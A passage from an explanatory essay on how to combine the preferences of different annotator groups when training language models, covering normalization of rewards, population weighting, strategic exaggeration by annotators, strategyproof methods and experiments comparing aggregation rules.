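Alamdari and colleagues prove that the average of all policies always reaches $q=1/e$, about 37%, however many types there are and whatever they want. In the one-prompt example, this average is the even lottery. The proof uses Grünbaum's theorem that if a flat plane cuts a convex shape through its center of mass, each side contains at least $1/e$ of the volume. A type's rewards are linear in the policy's probabilities, so the policies that type likes less than the average policy all lie on one side of such a plane. For a single prompt with $\ell$ responses, the guarantee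 is slightly better, $(1-1/\ell)^{\ell-1}$. This is 44% for three responses, and the even lottery in the example achieves 46%.

The guarantee can't be improved in general. The limit is reached when each of $\ell$ types *dislikes* a different response and is indifferent among the others. Every policy must then give some type its disliked response at least $1/\ell$ of the time, and most policies treat that type better. In the published illustration, each type instead likes a different response, and the even lottery does better than the guarantee, beating about 63% of policies for every type when $\ell$ is large.

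Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that meeting the 37% guarantee is no great achievement, because the average policy ignores everyone's preferences. They search for the highest achievable $q$ by guessing a $q$, working out the value each type needs to reach it, checking with a linear program whether any policy gives all types those values, and raising or lowering the guess.

Quantiles still depend on the list of responses. With the gibberish added, the max-quantile policy shifts to about 81% B and 19% C, a smaller change than under range or variance, which switch entirely to C. Both types now rank the policy above 94% of the alternatives, up from 53%, even though the majority's actual value has fallen. As with the veto core, the developer would first have to restrict the list to plausible responses, or a high quantile would mean very little.

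The assumption about people is also odd, because it treats a type's loss as large if many policies lie between the old one and the new one, whether or not the type would mind the difference.

### An experiment with unequal scales

Alamdari and colleagues compared the rules in a simulation of five warehouses that need inspection. Each warehouse can be normal, risky or in trouble, and an inspector can visit at most one at a time. Agents care about particular warehouses and lose reward when those are in trouble. Each agent's penalties were also scaled by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of agents, so with five agents, one agent's penalties could be 20 times another's for the same kind of trouble.

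They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when all agents do equally well, and also reported the geometric mean of their values. The table gives averages over ten random versions of each scenario.

| Rule | Gini, 5 agents with one warehouse each | Geometric mean | Gini, 10 agents with random sets | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Egalitarian | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
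| Sum of quantiles | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The utilitarian policy nearly ignored one of the agents. The egalitarian rule did only somewhat better because, when all rewards are penalties, the agent with the largest penalties looks worst off, so the inspector goes there. With five agents, the sum of quantiles, a version of the Borda score for policies, did as well as max-quantile.

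This is clear evidence that raw rewards on mismatched scales can make both classical rules perform badly, but weaker evidence for quantiles. The Gini index and the geometric mean were computed after rescaling each agent's values to a range of 0 to 1, which presupposes that unit range is the right normalization, while the utilitarian and egalitarian rules were applied to the raw rewards. A fairer test would have included the sum and the minimum of the rescaled values, which might have closed most of the gap with much less computation. And if the larger penalties were real, because trouble at one warehouse costs 20 times as much, a utilitarian would send the inspector there.

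### Normalization in current training

Developers who train on several rewards already have to choose a scale. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple weighted average as common practice. These rewards nearly always measure objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness or length, rather than the preferences of different groups of people. But the arithmetic is the same, so a developer could easily use the same code to combine the rewards of annotator types.

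The popular algorithm GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward lies above the group's average. With several rewards, developers usually add them first and standardize the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that this loses information. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and two sampled responses. Totals of 0 and 1 give scores of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2, even though the better response in the second case satisfies both rewards. GDPO standardizes each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. It improved training on tool use, mathematics and coding, with accuracy gains of up to 6.3% on the AIME mathematics competition.

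This is unit-variance scaling, applied separately to each prompt's sampled responses. Liu and colleagues can justify it for objectives by the better training results. Applied to annotator types, it would make the strong assumption that each type cares equally about every prompt. With two sampled responses, a type's standardized scores are −0.71 and 0.71 whether its rewards for them differ by 0.01 or by 10. The weighted sum then reduces to a vote on each prompt, in which the side with more weight always wins. Standardizing over all prompts at once would at least preserve differences in how much a type cares about each prompt.

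*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), an Alibaba report on a model that plans tasks on mobile phones, objects that standardizing each reward separately changes its effective weight and can reverse the ranking of two attempts. Normalizing likewise moves the choice from C to B in the running example. The report also objects to standardizing the total, because once the model succeeds on every attempt at a task, only a small efficiency bonus still varies. Dividing by its tiny standard deviation scales the bonus up to full size, so setting its weight to 0.1 has almost no effect. The report's solution is to keep the original sum and set a minimum for the divisor.

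That objection assumes that the original weights meant something. They do when an engineer decides that a unit of efficiency is worth a tenth of a success. But nobody has made such a decision about the fitted rewards of two annotator types, so there are no original weights to preserve.

Another problem with standardizing within each batch is that the scale drifts as the model changes. To train a system for answering medical questions, Xu, Liu and colleagues (*Quark Medical Alignment*, 2026) run the starting model on a validation set, record each reward's mean and standard deviation, and use these numbers for the rest of training. They also cap extreme scores, for example at 5 standard deviations. Freezing the numbers keeps the objective fixed, which would be an advantage for annotator types as well, but it makes each type's weight depend on how the starting model behaves. If that model seldom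 does what a type objects to, the type's standard deviation is small and its objection gets a large weight.

Xu and colleagues also tried adjusting the weights during training so that every reward contributed an equal share of the total. The weights swung back and forth, and some skills collapsed. When formatting improved quickly, the method cut the weight on formatting, the model's formatting got worse, and the weight went up again. Their replacement gives more weight to rewards that are below target and less to rewards that correlate with others. Senior physicians reviewed 100 hard cases and found 9 severe errors with the replacement, compared with 21 with the equal-share method. The correlation penalty would be strange to apply to people's preferences, because it ignores the sign of the correlation, so two types with exactly opposite preferences would both lose weight.

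Maura-Rivero and colleagues normalize each reward by a threshold, a satisfactory level above which extra reward has diminishing returns and below which shortfalls carry an extra penalty. They tried several settings for the harmlessness reward, and the best had a threshold of 0, which is an arbitrary point on a Bradley-Terry reward. The arbitrary threshold did no damage because they chose the setting by how well the resulting models scored with an automatic judge, and the tuned model was preferred or tied more often on harmlessness. Developers can make this check when combining objectives because one judge can assess whether the result is better overall, but when they combine annotator types, the judges are the annotators themselves, who disagree.

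### Asking people how strongly they feel

A developer could ask annotators how strong their preferences are instead of inferring this from their choices. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 answers. The annotators said these questions took about 6% to 10% longer than ordinary comparisons.

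Whitfill and Slocum's argument starts from trade-offs between prompts. One model might fix a dangerous medical error while another polishes the wording of two harmless answers. Someone who only says which response is better gives the first model one win and the second model two. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only such comparisons can always find the model a person likes best, since two people can agree on every comparison and still differ on which prompts matter most. Choice frequencies don't solve this, because nearly everyone would reject both a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley-Terry model would score the two as about equally bad.

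The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Training on stated payments favored the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on plain comparisons. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, payments favored the preferred model 92% of the time and comparisons 33%. This is good evidence that people can report the strength of their preferences in a way that reflects what they want overall.

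Training a full chatbot on the payment data had more mixed results. The model picked the preferred response about as often as one trained on comparisons (51.6% against 51.1%). It did better when cases were weighted by importance (56.7% against 52.8%), but worse on questions of style (55.6% against 66.7%). This is what we would expect if training shifts effort from small improvements to large ones.

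Whitfill and Slocum also report that stated payments don't follow the distribution that Bradley-Terry implies. This argument is less convincing, because the model makes an assumption about the noise in judging a single pair and leaves open how the strength of preference varies across pairs.

The study solves half of the problem for annotator types by showing how to measure whether one person cares more about prompt 1 than prompt 2. This would correct the distorted rewards that nearly unanimous comparisons produce, which would help both the Nash product and unit range. But the study doesn't show how to measure whether one person cares more than another. Whitfill and Slocum say explicitly that they are fitting a single preference, the developer's, and they divide each annotator's dollar answers by that annotator's standard deviation before pooling them, so the common scale is again unit variance.

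Using the unadjusted dollar amounts would not be neutral either. A wealthy annotator might offer \$10 for an improvement that a poorer one values more but would pay only \$2 for. The payments were also hypothetical, so annotators could state large numbers without giving anything up, and those who know that large numbers bring influence have a reason to exaggerate. Whitfill and Slocum suggest giving everyone a fixed budget to spread over the prompts. That would limit exaggeration, but it would also give everyone the same total, which is the same kind of assumption as equal ranges.

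### What evidence would justify a common scale

The best way to put the rewards on a common scale is probably to use *anchors*, which are comparisons where there is independent reason to think the types have equal stakes. For example, both types might compare complete answers with versions that stop halfway. If the fitted difference is 2 for the majority and 3.2 for the minority, and completeness matters equally to everyone, then the minority's rewards are inflated by a factor of 1.6. Dividing them by 1.6 gives $s=0.625$, and B wins. Unit range does something similar by accident when gibberish is added to the list, because it then comes close to assuming that gibberish is equally bad for everyone. If the anchors are chosen openly, other people can dispute them.

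Several anchors of different kinds are better than one. If the ratio between the types' fitted differences is 1.6 for truncated answers, garbled grammar and replies in the wrong language, a difference in noise is a natural explanation. If the ratio varies, the types probably care about different things, and no single factor will correct for the difference. A constant ratio doesn't prove that the types differ in noise, because a type that cares 1.6 times as much about everything would produce the same pattern.

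The developer could help separate these two explanations with an experiment that reduces the noise without changing the preferences, such as giving some annotators of each type more time or paying them for consistency. If the majority's fitted rewards then grow much more than the minority's, part of the original gap was carelessness. If both grow in proportion, carelessness is a less likely explanation, though the types could still differ in noise that extra time doesn't remove.

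When the stakes are high, evidence from outside the comparisons may be more informative than any of this. If members of one type stop using a product after an offensive reply, or a medical answer delays their treatment, the harm can be measured in lost use or worse health. Someone still has to judge how these harms compare, but they would be judging events in people's lives rather than the output of a reward model.

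A developer needs more evidence when the decision is close. With equal weights, B wins only if $s$ lies between 0.50 and 0.67, a narrow range that few of these methods could establish with confidence. With weights of 70% and 30%, A wins for every $s$ below 1.17, so a developer who weights types by population would only have to rule out that the minority's rewards are understated by more than about 17% relative to the majority's. The raw rewards, unit range, unit variance and the mean-and-maximum rule all give values of $s$ below that limit, with or without the gibberish.

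## How much should a group's size count?

In the running example, the highest raw score moves from C to A when the weights change from equal to 70/30, even though nobody's rewards have changed. Each rule uses a type's population share differently.

| Rule | What the share $w_k$ does |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Multiplies the type's value, $w_kV_k$ |
| Nash product | Is the exponent on the type's gain, $(V_k-d_k)^{w_k}$ |
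| Random dictatorship | Is the probability of giving the type's favorite |
| Proportional veto core | Is the fraction of policies the type can block |
| Max-min | Nothing |

Moore and colleagues write the sum and the Nash product this way, but they also multiply each group's utility by its size before taking the minimum. That version favors small groups, because a small group's weighted utility is low. With 70/30 shares it would give C 35% of the time and B otherwise, and with 97/3 shares it would give C 93% of the time. Their participants saw only groups of equal size, so the results don't depend on this choice.

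### Moving the majority's share

Let $w$ be the majority's share. The raw utilitarian scores of A, B and C are $3w$, $2$ and $5(1-w)$, so C wins when $w$ is below 0.60, B wins from there to 0.667, and A wins above that. If we rescale each type's rewards to run from 0 to 1, the scores become $w$, $0.4+0.267w$ and $1-w$, and the thresholds fall to about 0.47 and 0.55. Rescaling therefore changes the winner for every share between about 0.47 and 0.67. Between about 0.55 and 0.60, it changes the winner from C, the minority's favorite, to A, the majority's favorite.

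With starting levels of 0, the probabilities given by the weighted Nash product change gradually with $w$. When $w$ is below 0.60, the product gives C with probability $1-5w/3$ and otherwise B. When $w$ is above 0.667, it gives A with probability $3w-2$ and otherwise B. These thresholds match those of the raw sum only because B is worth 2 to both types. Rescaling a type's rewards doesn't move the Nash product's thresholds.

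| Majority's share | Raw sum | Unit-range sum | Nash product | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C | B | 83% B, 17% C | 50% A, 50% C |
| 58% | C | A | 97% B, 3% C | 58% A, 42% C |
| 65% | B | A | B | 65% A, 35% C |
| 70% | A | A | 90% B, 10% A | 70% A, 30% C |
| 80% | A | A | 60% B, 40% A | 80% A, 20% C |

A small error in the majority's share can therefore matter a great deal under the utilitarian rule. When that share is near two thirds, raising it by one percentage point can reduce the minority's value from 2 to 0. Under the Nash product, the same increase moves 3 percentage points of probability from B to A and lowers the minority's value by 0.06. A KL penalty makes the utilitarian jump smaller but doesn't remove it. With $\beta=0.1$ and equal reference probabilities, raising the majority's share from 65% to 70% raises the probability of A under the raw sum from 36%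 to 73%.

### One person, one weight

The usual argument for weighting groups by population share is anonymity, the requirement that a decision depend on how many people want something and not on who they are. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2012) note in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* that some theorists consider anonymity a minimum requirement for a democratic procedure.

Equal weight per type is far from anonymous when the types differ in size. With a 70/30 split, each member of the minority counts 2.3 times as much as a member of the majority, and with a 99/1 split, 99 times as much. Some institutions accept such ratios, such as the US Senate, which gives every state two seats. Kirsch's *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* cites the Senate as a reason to doubt that larger states must always have more votes. But states are legal entities, unlike the clusters an algorithm produces.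 Equal weights make more sense when types represent considerations rather than constituencies. If one type notices factual errors and another notices tone, the number of annotators of each type is a poor measure of how much accuracy matters.

Many institutions choose something in between. When Kurz and colleagues wrote, Germany had 16.3% of the European Union's population and 8.4% of the votes in its Council, while Malta had 0.1% of the population and 0.8% of the votes. These weights grew roughly with the square root of population. Lionel Penrose had argued for such a rule in 1946. Suppose each country's delegate votes with the country's majority, and each citizen independently votes yes or no with equal probability. The chance that one citizen decides the vote in a country of $n$ people is then about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. In a country four times as large, this chance is half as big, so the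 larger country needs only twice the voting power for all citizens to have equal influence.

Square-root weights are a compromise between equal weights and population shares, but Penrose's argument for them doesn't apply to annotator types, because the members of a type largely agree by definition. In the running example, square-root weights give the majority 60.4% of the weight, so the raw sum chooses B, whereas equal weights choose C and population shares choose A. Kurz and colleagues extend Penrose's argument to decisions along a scale, such as the size of a subsidy. They show that the square root is right when everyone's views are independent, but that weights should be roughly proportional to size when people resemble others in their group and the groups differ from each other. Kirsch reaches a similar conclusion by asking which weights bring the delegates' vote closest to a popular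 vote. The best weight for a group is the expected margin of the vote inside it, or the net number of people for whom its delegate speaks. For a group of 10,000, that is about 80 if the members flip coins and 10,000 if they always agree.

*Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters* (2021) combines the schemes. In its model, where voters influence one another, the best weight for a group is a constant shared by all groups plus an amount that grows with the square root of the group's size. This result also assumes delegates who can only vote yes or no. A reward model provides more information than such a vote. Its fitted differences already shrink when the members of a type disagree, so square-root weights would discount the same disagreement twice.

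### Splitting and merging types

A more practical problem with equal weight per type is that the weights depend on how the types are counted. If there is one majority type and one minority type, each has half the total weight. But if a clustering method splits the majority into two types with identical rewards, the majority's share rises to two thirds.

| Types | Majority's total weight | Raw sum | Unit-range sum | Nash product | Max-min |
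|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority and minority | 1/2 | C | B | 83% B, 17% C | B |
| Majority split in two | 2/3 | A or B | A | B | B |
| Majority split in three | 3/4 | A | A | 75% B, 25% A | B |
| Minority split in two | 1/3 | C | C | 56% B, 44% C | B |

These splits would not matter if types were weighted by population share, because the shares of the parts add up to the share of the whole. With equal weights, the policy depends partly on how many clusters the developer chooses to fit. This probably favors large groups, because they provide more comparisons, so a clustering method can detect finer differences within them and may divide them into more types. Group size would then affect the policy by an amount nobody chose, even though equal weighting is meant to ignore it.

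Duplicating a type doesn't change the max-min policy, but splitting a type can if the split reveals real differences. Suppose half of the minority values A, B and C at 0, 1 and 6, and the other half at 0, 3 and 4. Their average is the same 0, 2 and 5 as before. If the halves are treated as separate types, the first half is worst off under B, so the max-min policy changes from always giving B to a lottery with 5/11 A, 3/11 B and 3/11 C, where all three types get 1.91. A population-weighted sum doesn't change, provided that the merged type's reward is the true average of its members' rewards. Bradley-Terry fits to mixed groups only approximate that average, so in practice a split can change the sum too.

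### Share of what?

A type's size can be measured by its share of the annotators, of the comparisons, or of the people whom the model will affect. Suppose 700 majority annotators make 100 comparisons each and 300 minority annotators make 200 each. The majority is then 70% of annotators but makes only 54% of comparisons. If it is 64% of users, the raw sum is highest for A when types are weighted by their share of annotators, for C when weighted by comparisons, and for B when weighted by users.

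Pooled training weights each annotator type by its share of the comparisons. Wojtowicz and colleagues show this for choices between two responses, assuming that rewards are linear in known features and that training and deployment involve the same mix of prompts. Under these assumptions, the trained model has the same average effect on people as a lottery. For each prompt, the lottery picks one of the people who labeled it, in proportion to how many labels each gave, and copies that person's choice. A type that does most of the labeling on medical prompts therefore mostly decides the medical answers, whatever its share elsewhere. The developer sets these weights just by choosing which annotators to recruit and which prompts to assign them.

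If the aim is to serve the people affected, each type should count in proportion to its share of those people. With a separate reward model for each type, the developer can put any weights into the welfare function after fitting. In pooled training, the developer can *reweight* the data. If type $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the people affected and $c_k$ of the comparisons, each of its comparisons gets a weight of $p_k/c_k$ in the loss. In the example, the weight is 1.19 for the majority and 0.78 for the minority. Reweighting corrects the shares, but the fitted reward is still a Borda-like ranking rather than an average.

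Reweighting also reduces precision. For estimating an overall average, $n$ reweighted comparisons give about the same precision as $n/\sum_k(p_k^2/c_k)$ comparisons from a sample with the right shares. That is 96% of $n$ here, but it falls to 29% if a type is 30% of the people affected and supplies 3% of the comparisons. Each of that type's comparisons then counts ten times, including the careless ones. Training separate reward models doesn't avoid the problem, since the model for the type with the fewest comparisons is still the least accurate.

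Estimating $p_k$ is harder than using it, because a census records age and language, not annotator type, and people of the same age can belong to different types. The developer could ask a random sample of users to make a few comparisons that separate the types. In the running example, a choice between A and C identifies almost everyone. With 1,000 users and a true share of 64%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, which is barely enough to place the share between the thresholds of 60% and 66.7%. A sample of users will still miss people who don't use the model but are affected by it, such as patients waiting for a kidney that an algorithm allocates.

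### Fair weights, unequal wins

An annotator type with 30% of the weight in a sum usually won't win 30% of disputes. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied a proposal for self-driving cars that describes each person's values as a list of coefficients and averages the lists. They consider two groups, each of whose members agree with one another, and scale every list to length 1. The more the groups disagree, the larger the angle between their lists. If everyone reports their values honestly, a 30% minority wins the following fractions of disputed cases.

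| Angle between the groups | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 60° | 28% |
| 90° | 26% |
| 120° | 21% |
| 150° | 13% |
| 180° | 0% |

When the groups' preferences are exact opposites, the average list points in the majority's direction. The minority's weight makes the numbers in the list smaller but doesn't change that direction, so the minority does worst when it disagrees most with the majority.

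A utilitarian needn't see this as a fault. The average settles each dispute in favor of the side with more at stake in total, so the minority wins the cases where it has the most to lose relative to the majority. But population weights are the wrong choice for anyone who wants 30% of people to get their way 30% of the time. Feffer and colleagues point out that random dictatorship does achieve that.

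*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) found signs of a similar bias in real data. It used answers to the Moral Machine survey to learn a preference model for each country, and compared voting rules with a single model trained on everyone's answers. The single model performed much like approval voting, which suggests that it favors majority and plurality opinions.

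### Gaining influence by exaggerating

In a weighted sum, scaling up a group's rewards works like increasing its weight. The minority in the running example has 30% of the weight, and it would get C if its fitted rewards were 1.56 times as large. Its annotators can't report rewards directly, but they can inflate the fitted rewards by choosing the option they prefer more often than their true preferences would lead them to. They would only need to choose B over A 96% of the time instead of 88%, and C over B 99% of the time instead of 95%.

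The majority can do the same, with more weight. Suppose fitted rewards must lie between 0 and 5. The majority's annotators can produce rewards of 5, 0 and 0 for A, B and C by almost always choosing A and pretending to be indifferent between B and C. With 70% of the weight, A then scores at least 3.5, and the minority can't raise any other response above 1.5. Any group with more than half the weight can guarantee its favorite in this way. At a majority share of 62%, answering strategically instead of honestly changes the winner from the compromise B to A.

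Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) analyze this kind of contest in *The Battling Influencers Game*. Each participant reports a position, the system takes a weighted sum, and each participant wants the result close to its own target. If all targets differ, then in every stable outcome (a pure Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own report) all participants except at most one exaggerate as far as the system allows. Suppose two participants can report anything from 0 to 6 and the system averages their reports. If their targets are 1 and 2, the first reports 0 and the second reports 4, which is past the midpoint of the range, so the result is exactly the second participant's target of 2.

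Normalization stops a group from gaining by inflating all its rewards, but the group can still lie in other ways. In Feffer and colleagues' model, each group's coefficients form a vector of length 1, so a group can misreport only the vector's direction. The majority can still always find a report that cancels the minority's influence, and it wins every dispute whenever a stable outcome exists. No stable outcome exists if the groups are similar in size and their vectors point in nearly opposite directions. For a 30% minority, this happens when the angle between the vectors is about 155° or more.

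Max-min creates a different incentive, because the minority's annotators could gain by answering less carefully. If that halved their estimated rewards, the policy would move to 71% B and 29% C, and their true value would rise from 2 to 2.86.

These results show what people could gain and don't establish how annotators behave. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says that annotators become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, but a paid worker who labels a few hundred pairs among thousands of colleagues has little reason to learn it. The risk of strategic answers seems greater when a developer invites the public to take part, or when an organized group can supply many of the answers. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group can act strategically without coordinating if they know the groups' sizes and the direction of the aggregate.

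### What honesty costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows with small examples that neither the average nor max-min is strategyproof. In one example, two labelers each care about only one feature of a response, say brevity for the first and warmth for the second. Response $a$ scores 1/2 on both features, and response $b$ scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both labelers report honestly, the total reward is 1 for $a$ and 3/4 for $b$, so the system chooses $a$. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, the total for $a$ drops to 1/2 while the total for $b$ stays at 3/4. The system then chooses $b$, and the first labeler's true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

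They also prove that with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average reward. In the worst case, every labeler has a different favorite and all of them like the same other response almost as much, so choosing that response would be nearly ideal for everyone. But a classic voting theorem implies that a strategyproof rule must essentially pick some labeler's favorite or choose between two options fixed in advance, perhaps at random. The loss is much smaller in the running example, where random dictatorship achieves an average reward of 1.92, or 91% of the maximum of 2.1.

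When each prompt offers only two responses and rewards are linear, more rules are strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues record only which response each person prefers on each prompt, then combine these votes by any rule under which extra support never hurts a response. People gain nothing by exaggerating because the strength of a preference doesn't count. For the same reason, the 10% of people who find a response offensive would have no more influence than if they mildly disliked it.

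Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a median instead. Their method fits a list of coefficients for each labeler, takes the median of each coefficient across labelers, and chooses the policy that does best under a cautious estimate of these medians. An extreme report can't drag a median far. If the system knew everyone's reported coefficients exactly, lying would never help. With $n$ comparisons per labeler and $d$ features, the possible gain from lying is at most proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, and larger if the comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. The loss in average reward is at most of the order of

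$$\sqrt{\frac dk}+k\sqrt{\frac dn},$$

again with a factor for coverage in the second term. More labelers reduce the first term but increase the second, so doubling the number of labelers requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term constant.

The guarantee holds only if the developer can adjust each feature of the policy independently, for example by making responses warmer without making them longer, and if the median coefficient approaches the mean as the number of labelers grows. The second condition is reasonable if opinions are spread symmetrically around an average, but it fails for distinct types. If 70% of labelers share one list of coefficients and 30% share another, the median is the majority's list, however many labelers there are. Suppose the majority's coefficient on some feature is 1 and the minority's is −4. The mean is −0.5 and the median is 1,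 so the method increases the feature when a utilitarian would reduce it. Feffer and colleagues make the same criticism of medians, noting that with two united groups, the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. A less ambitious standard is population-bounded manipulability, under which a group's size limits how much it can gain by lying.

Another approach is to make people pay for their influence. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask labelers for probabilities instead of choices. In their example, one labeler gives the first of two answers a probability of 0.6, and everyone else gives it 0.2. The system takes the lowest probability anyone assigns to each answer and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the first answer gets 1/3. If the lone labeler claims 13/15 instead of 0.6, the first answer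 gets exactly 0.6.

To prevent this, Park and colleagues choose the result $p$ that minimizes the total distance $\sum_i d(P_i,p)$ from the labelers' reports $P_i$, and charge labeler $i$

$$\sum_{j\ne i}d(P_j,p)-\min_q\sum_{j\ne i}d(P_j,q).$$

The charge is the harm that labeler $i$'s report does to the others, compared with the best result for them alone. That best result doesn't depend on labeler $i$'s report. The rest of the charge is the others' total distance from the actual result, and adding labeler $i$'s own distance gives the total for the whole group. An honest report makes the system minimize this total, so honesty is the best strategy whatever the others report. With a suitable measure of distance, the same charges work for a family of rules, including the one in the example.

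Such charges need someone with the power to collect them. Park and colleagues suggest a government agency that taxes labelers or a company that adjusts their pay. The proof also assumes that a unit of payment matters as much to each labeler as a unit of distance from their preferred result. A labeler rich enough to care half as much about money would again benefit from exaggerating.

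## Do the rules produce different trained policies?

Training with the average, max-min or the Nash product produces the same policy as ordinary training on some weighted sum of the types' rewards. Two of these rules can therefore produce different policies only if their weights differ, and even then the policies may differ too little to notice.

### When the rules should agree

Suppose there are two types, and two rules give the first type weights of $\lambda$ and $\lambda'$, with the rest going to the second type. If $\Delta_k$ is type $k$'s reward difference between two responses, the log-odds of choosing one response over the other differ between the two policies by

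$$\frac{(\lambda-\lambda')(\Delta_1-\Delta_2)}{\beta}.$$

The trained policies differ little if the weights are close, if the types nearly agree, or if the KL penalty is heavy. In the running example with $\beta=0.1$, the majority's weight is 0.70 under the average and 0.63 under max-min. The majority prefers A to B by 1 and the minority prefers B to A by 2, so the odds of A over B are about eight times as high under the average as under max-min. With $\beta=1$, the weights are 0.70 and 0.69, and the odds differ by about 3%.

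The table shows the policies for 70/30 shares and equal reference probabilities. For the Nash product, the developer maximizes the weighted geometric mean of the type values so that $\beta$ is comparable across the first three rows.

| Rule | A, B, C at $\beta=0.1$ | A, B, C at $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 73%, 27%, 0% | 41%, 37%, 22% |
| Nash product | 29%, 63%, 8% | 40%, 37%, 23% |
| Max-min | 22%, 64%, 13% | 39%, 37%, 24% |
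| Random dictatorship | 70%, 0%, 30% | 50%, 20%, 31% |

Random dictatorship still differs from the other rules at $\beta=1$ because it mixes the types' separate policies instead of adding their rewards. It therefore gives the compromise B little probability.

A heavier penalty doesn't always bring the weights closer together. At $\beta=10$, max-min gives the majority all the weight, because the policy now stays close to the even lottery, under which the majority is worse off. But the weights matter less at this penalty, so no response's probability differs by more than about 4 percentage points between max-min and the average.

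Even without a penalty, the rules agree if the compromise response is good enough. If B were worth 2.2 to each type instead of 2, the average, max-min and the Nash product would all give B every time. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how language models behave in two-player games, scores outcomes by the sum of the payoffs, the lower payoff, and the product of the players' gains over their lowest payoffs. These three scores also largely agree, so the main results use only the sum. In the game of Chicken, however, the sum often ties mutual cooperation with an outcome in which one player gives way, while the other two scores favor only mutual cooperation.

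The rules produce the most different policies when the types are opposed, their sizes are very unequal and no compromise response is available. Suppose there are only two responses, and 95% of annotators give the first a reward of 1 and the second 0, while the other 5% do the reverse. Without a penalty, the average always chooses the first response. The Nash product and random dictatorship choose the second response 5% of the time, and max-min chooses it half the time.

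### Reranking consensus statements

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* compared three rules using human ratings. Small groups in Britain wrote opinions on political questions, and a 70-billion-parameter language model drafted 16 consensus statements for each group. Depending on the rule, the system picked the draft with the highest mean, product or minimum of the members' predicted agreement scores, and the members rated the chosen statements on a seven-point scale.

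The researchers compared each pair of rules on each of the three welfare scores. They expected each rule to do best on its own score, but none did. Only one of the nine comparisons showed a reliable difference, and it was the opposite of what they expected. Statements chosen by the mean had higher minimum ratings than statements chosen by the minimum. This may be a fluke, because if the nine comparisons were independent and there were no real differences, at least one would still fall outside its 95% interval 37% of the time.

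The researchers suggest that the rules favor similar statements because choosing by the mean already helps the strongest dissenter. Their main evaluation supports this, since choosing by the mean also raised the minimum rating compared with an unselected draft. In about half the cases in that evaluation, everyone in the group was already on the same side of the question. Picking the best of 16 drafts also can't move a policy far from the reference, since the KL divergence is at most about 1.8.

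Measurement problems could also have contributed, because the reward model that predicted agreement learned only from pairs of statements rated by the same person. Its scores therefore had no common zero point across participants, and the lowest score may not have belonged to the person who agreed least. The experiment still compares the rules cleanly, as a developer would apply them, because the language model and reward model were the same throughout.

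### Changing only the rule during training

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) varied the rule during training. They treated each country in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys as a group and trained a small model, Gemma-2B, to predict how a typical group would answer. A separate predictor for each country supplied a reward based on how close the model came to that country's answers. They combined the rewards on each question by taking their average, minimum or maximum, or by using an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly so far.

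The adaptive rule reportedly gave consistently fairer results, with competitive alignment scores. The fairness index is $1/(1+\mathrm{CV}^2)$, where CV is the standard deviation of the countries' rewards divided by their mean. It equals 1 whenever all countries get the same reward, even a low one, and two countries with rewards of 0.9 and 0.7 score 0.98. The adaptive rule reached about 0.99 with two of the reward measures, but a baseline without this training scored between 0.83 and 0.98, so there was little room for improvement. The adaptive rule also becomes the plain average whenever the index is at least 0.9, so the two rules may have been identical for much of the training.

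Xiong and Singh provide another controlled comparison, although their rewards measure objectives such as harmlessness and not the preferences of annotator types. Their method replaces a nonlinear rule with a series of weighted sums:

1. Choose a target score, and consider all lists of values that reach it under the rule.
2. Estimate the current policy's values and find the nearest list that reaches the target.
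3. Use the direction from the current values to that list as the weights for the next weighted sum.
4. Repeat, averaging the directions over the rounds.

In practice, the method trains one policy per objective and then changes only the mix of these policies. The experiment used Llama 2 7B, seven rounds and the isoelastic rule with $\alpha=0.5$, which is halfway between the average and the Nash product. One baseline mixed the same policies with fixed weights. The table gives the distance from the target for both methods, where lower is better.

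| Weights in the rule | Harmless and helpful: adjusted | Fixed | Harmless and humorous: adjusted | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.229 | 0.808 | 0.335 | 0.337 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.051 | 0.079 | 0.578 | 0.572 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.103 | 0.720 | 0.723 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.800 | 0.630 | 0.722 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.184 | 1.137 | 0.217 | 0.396 |

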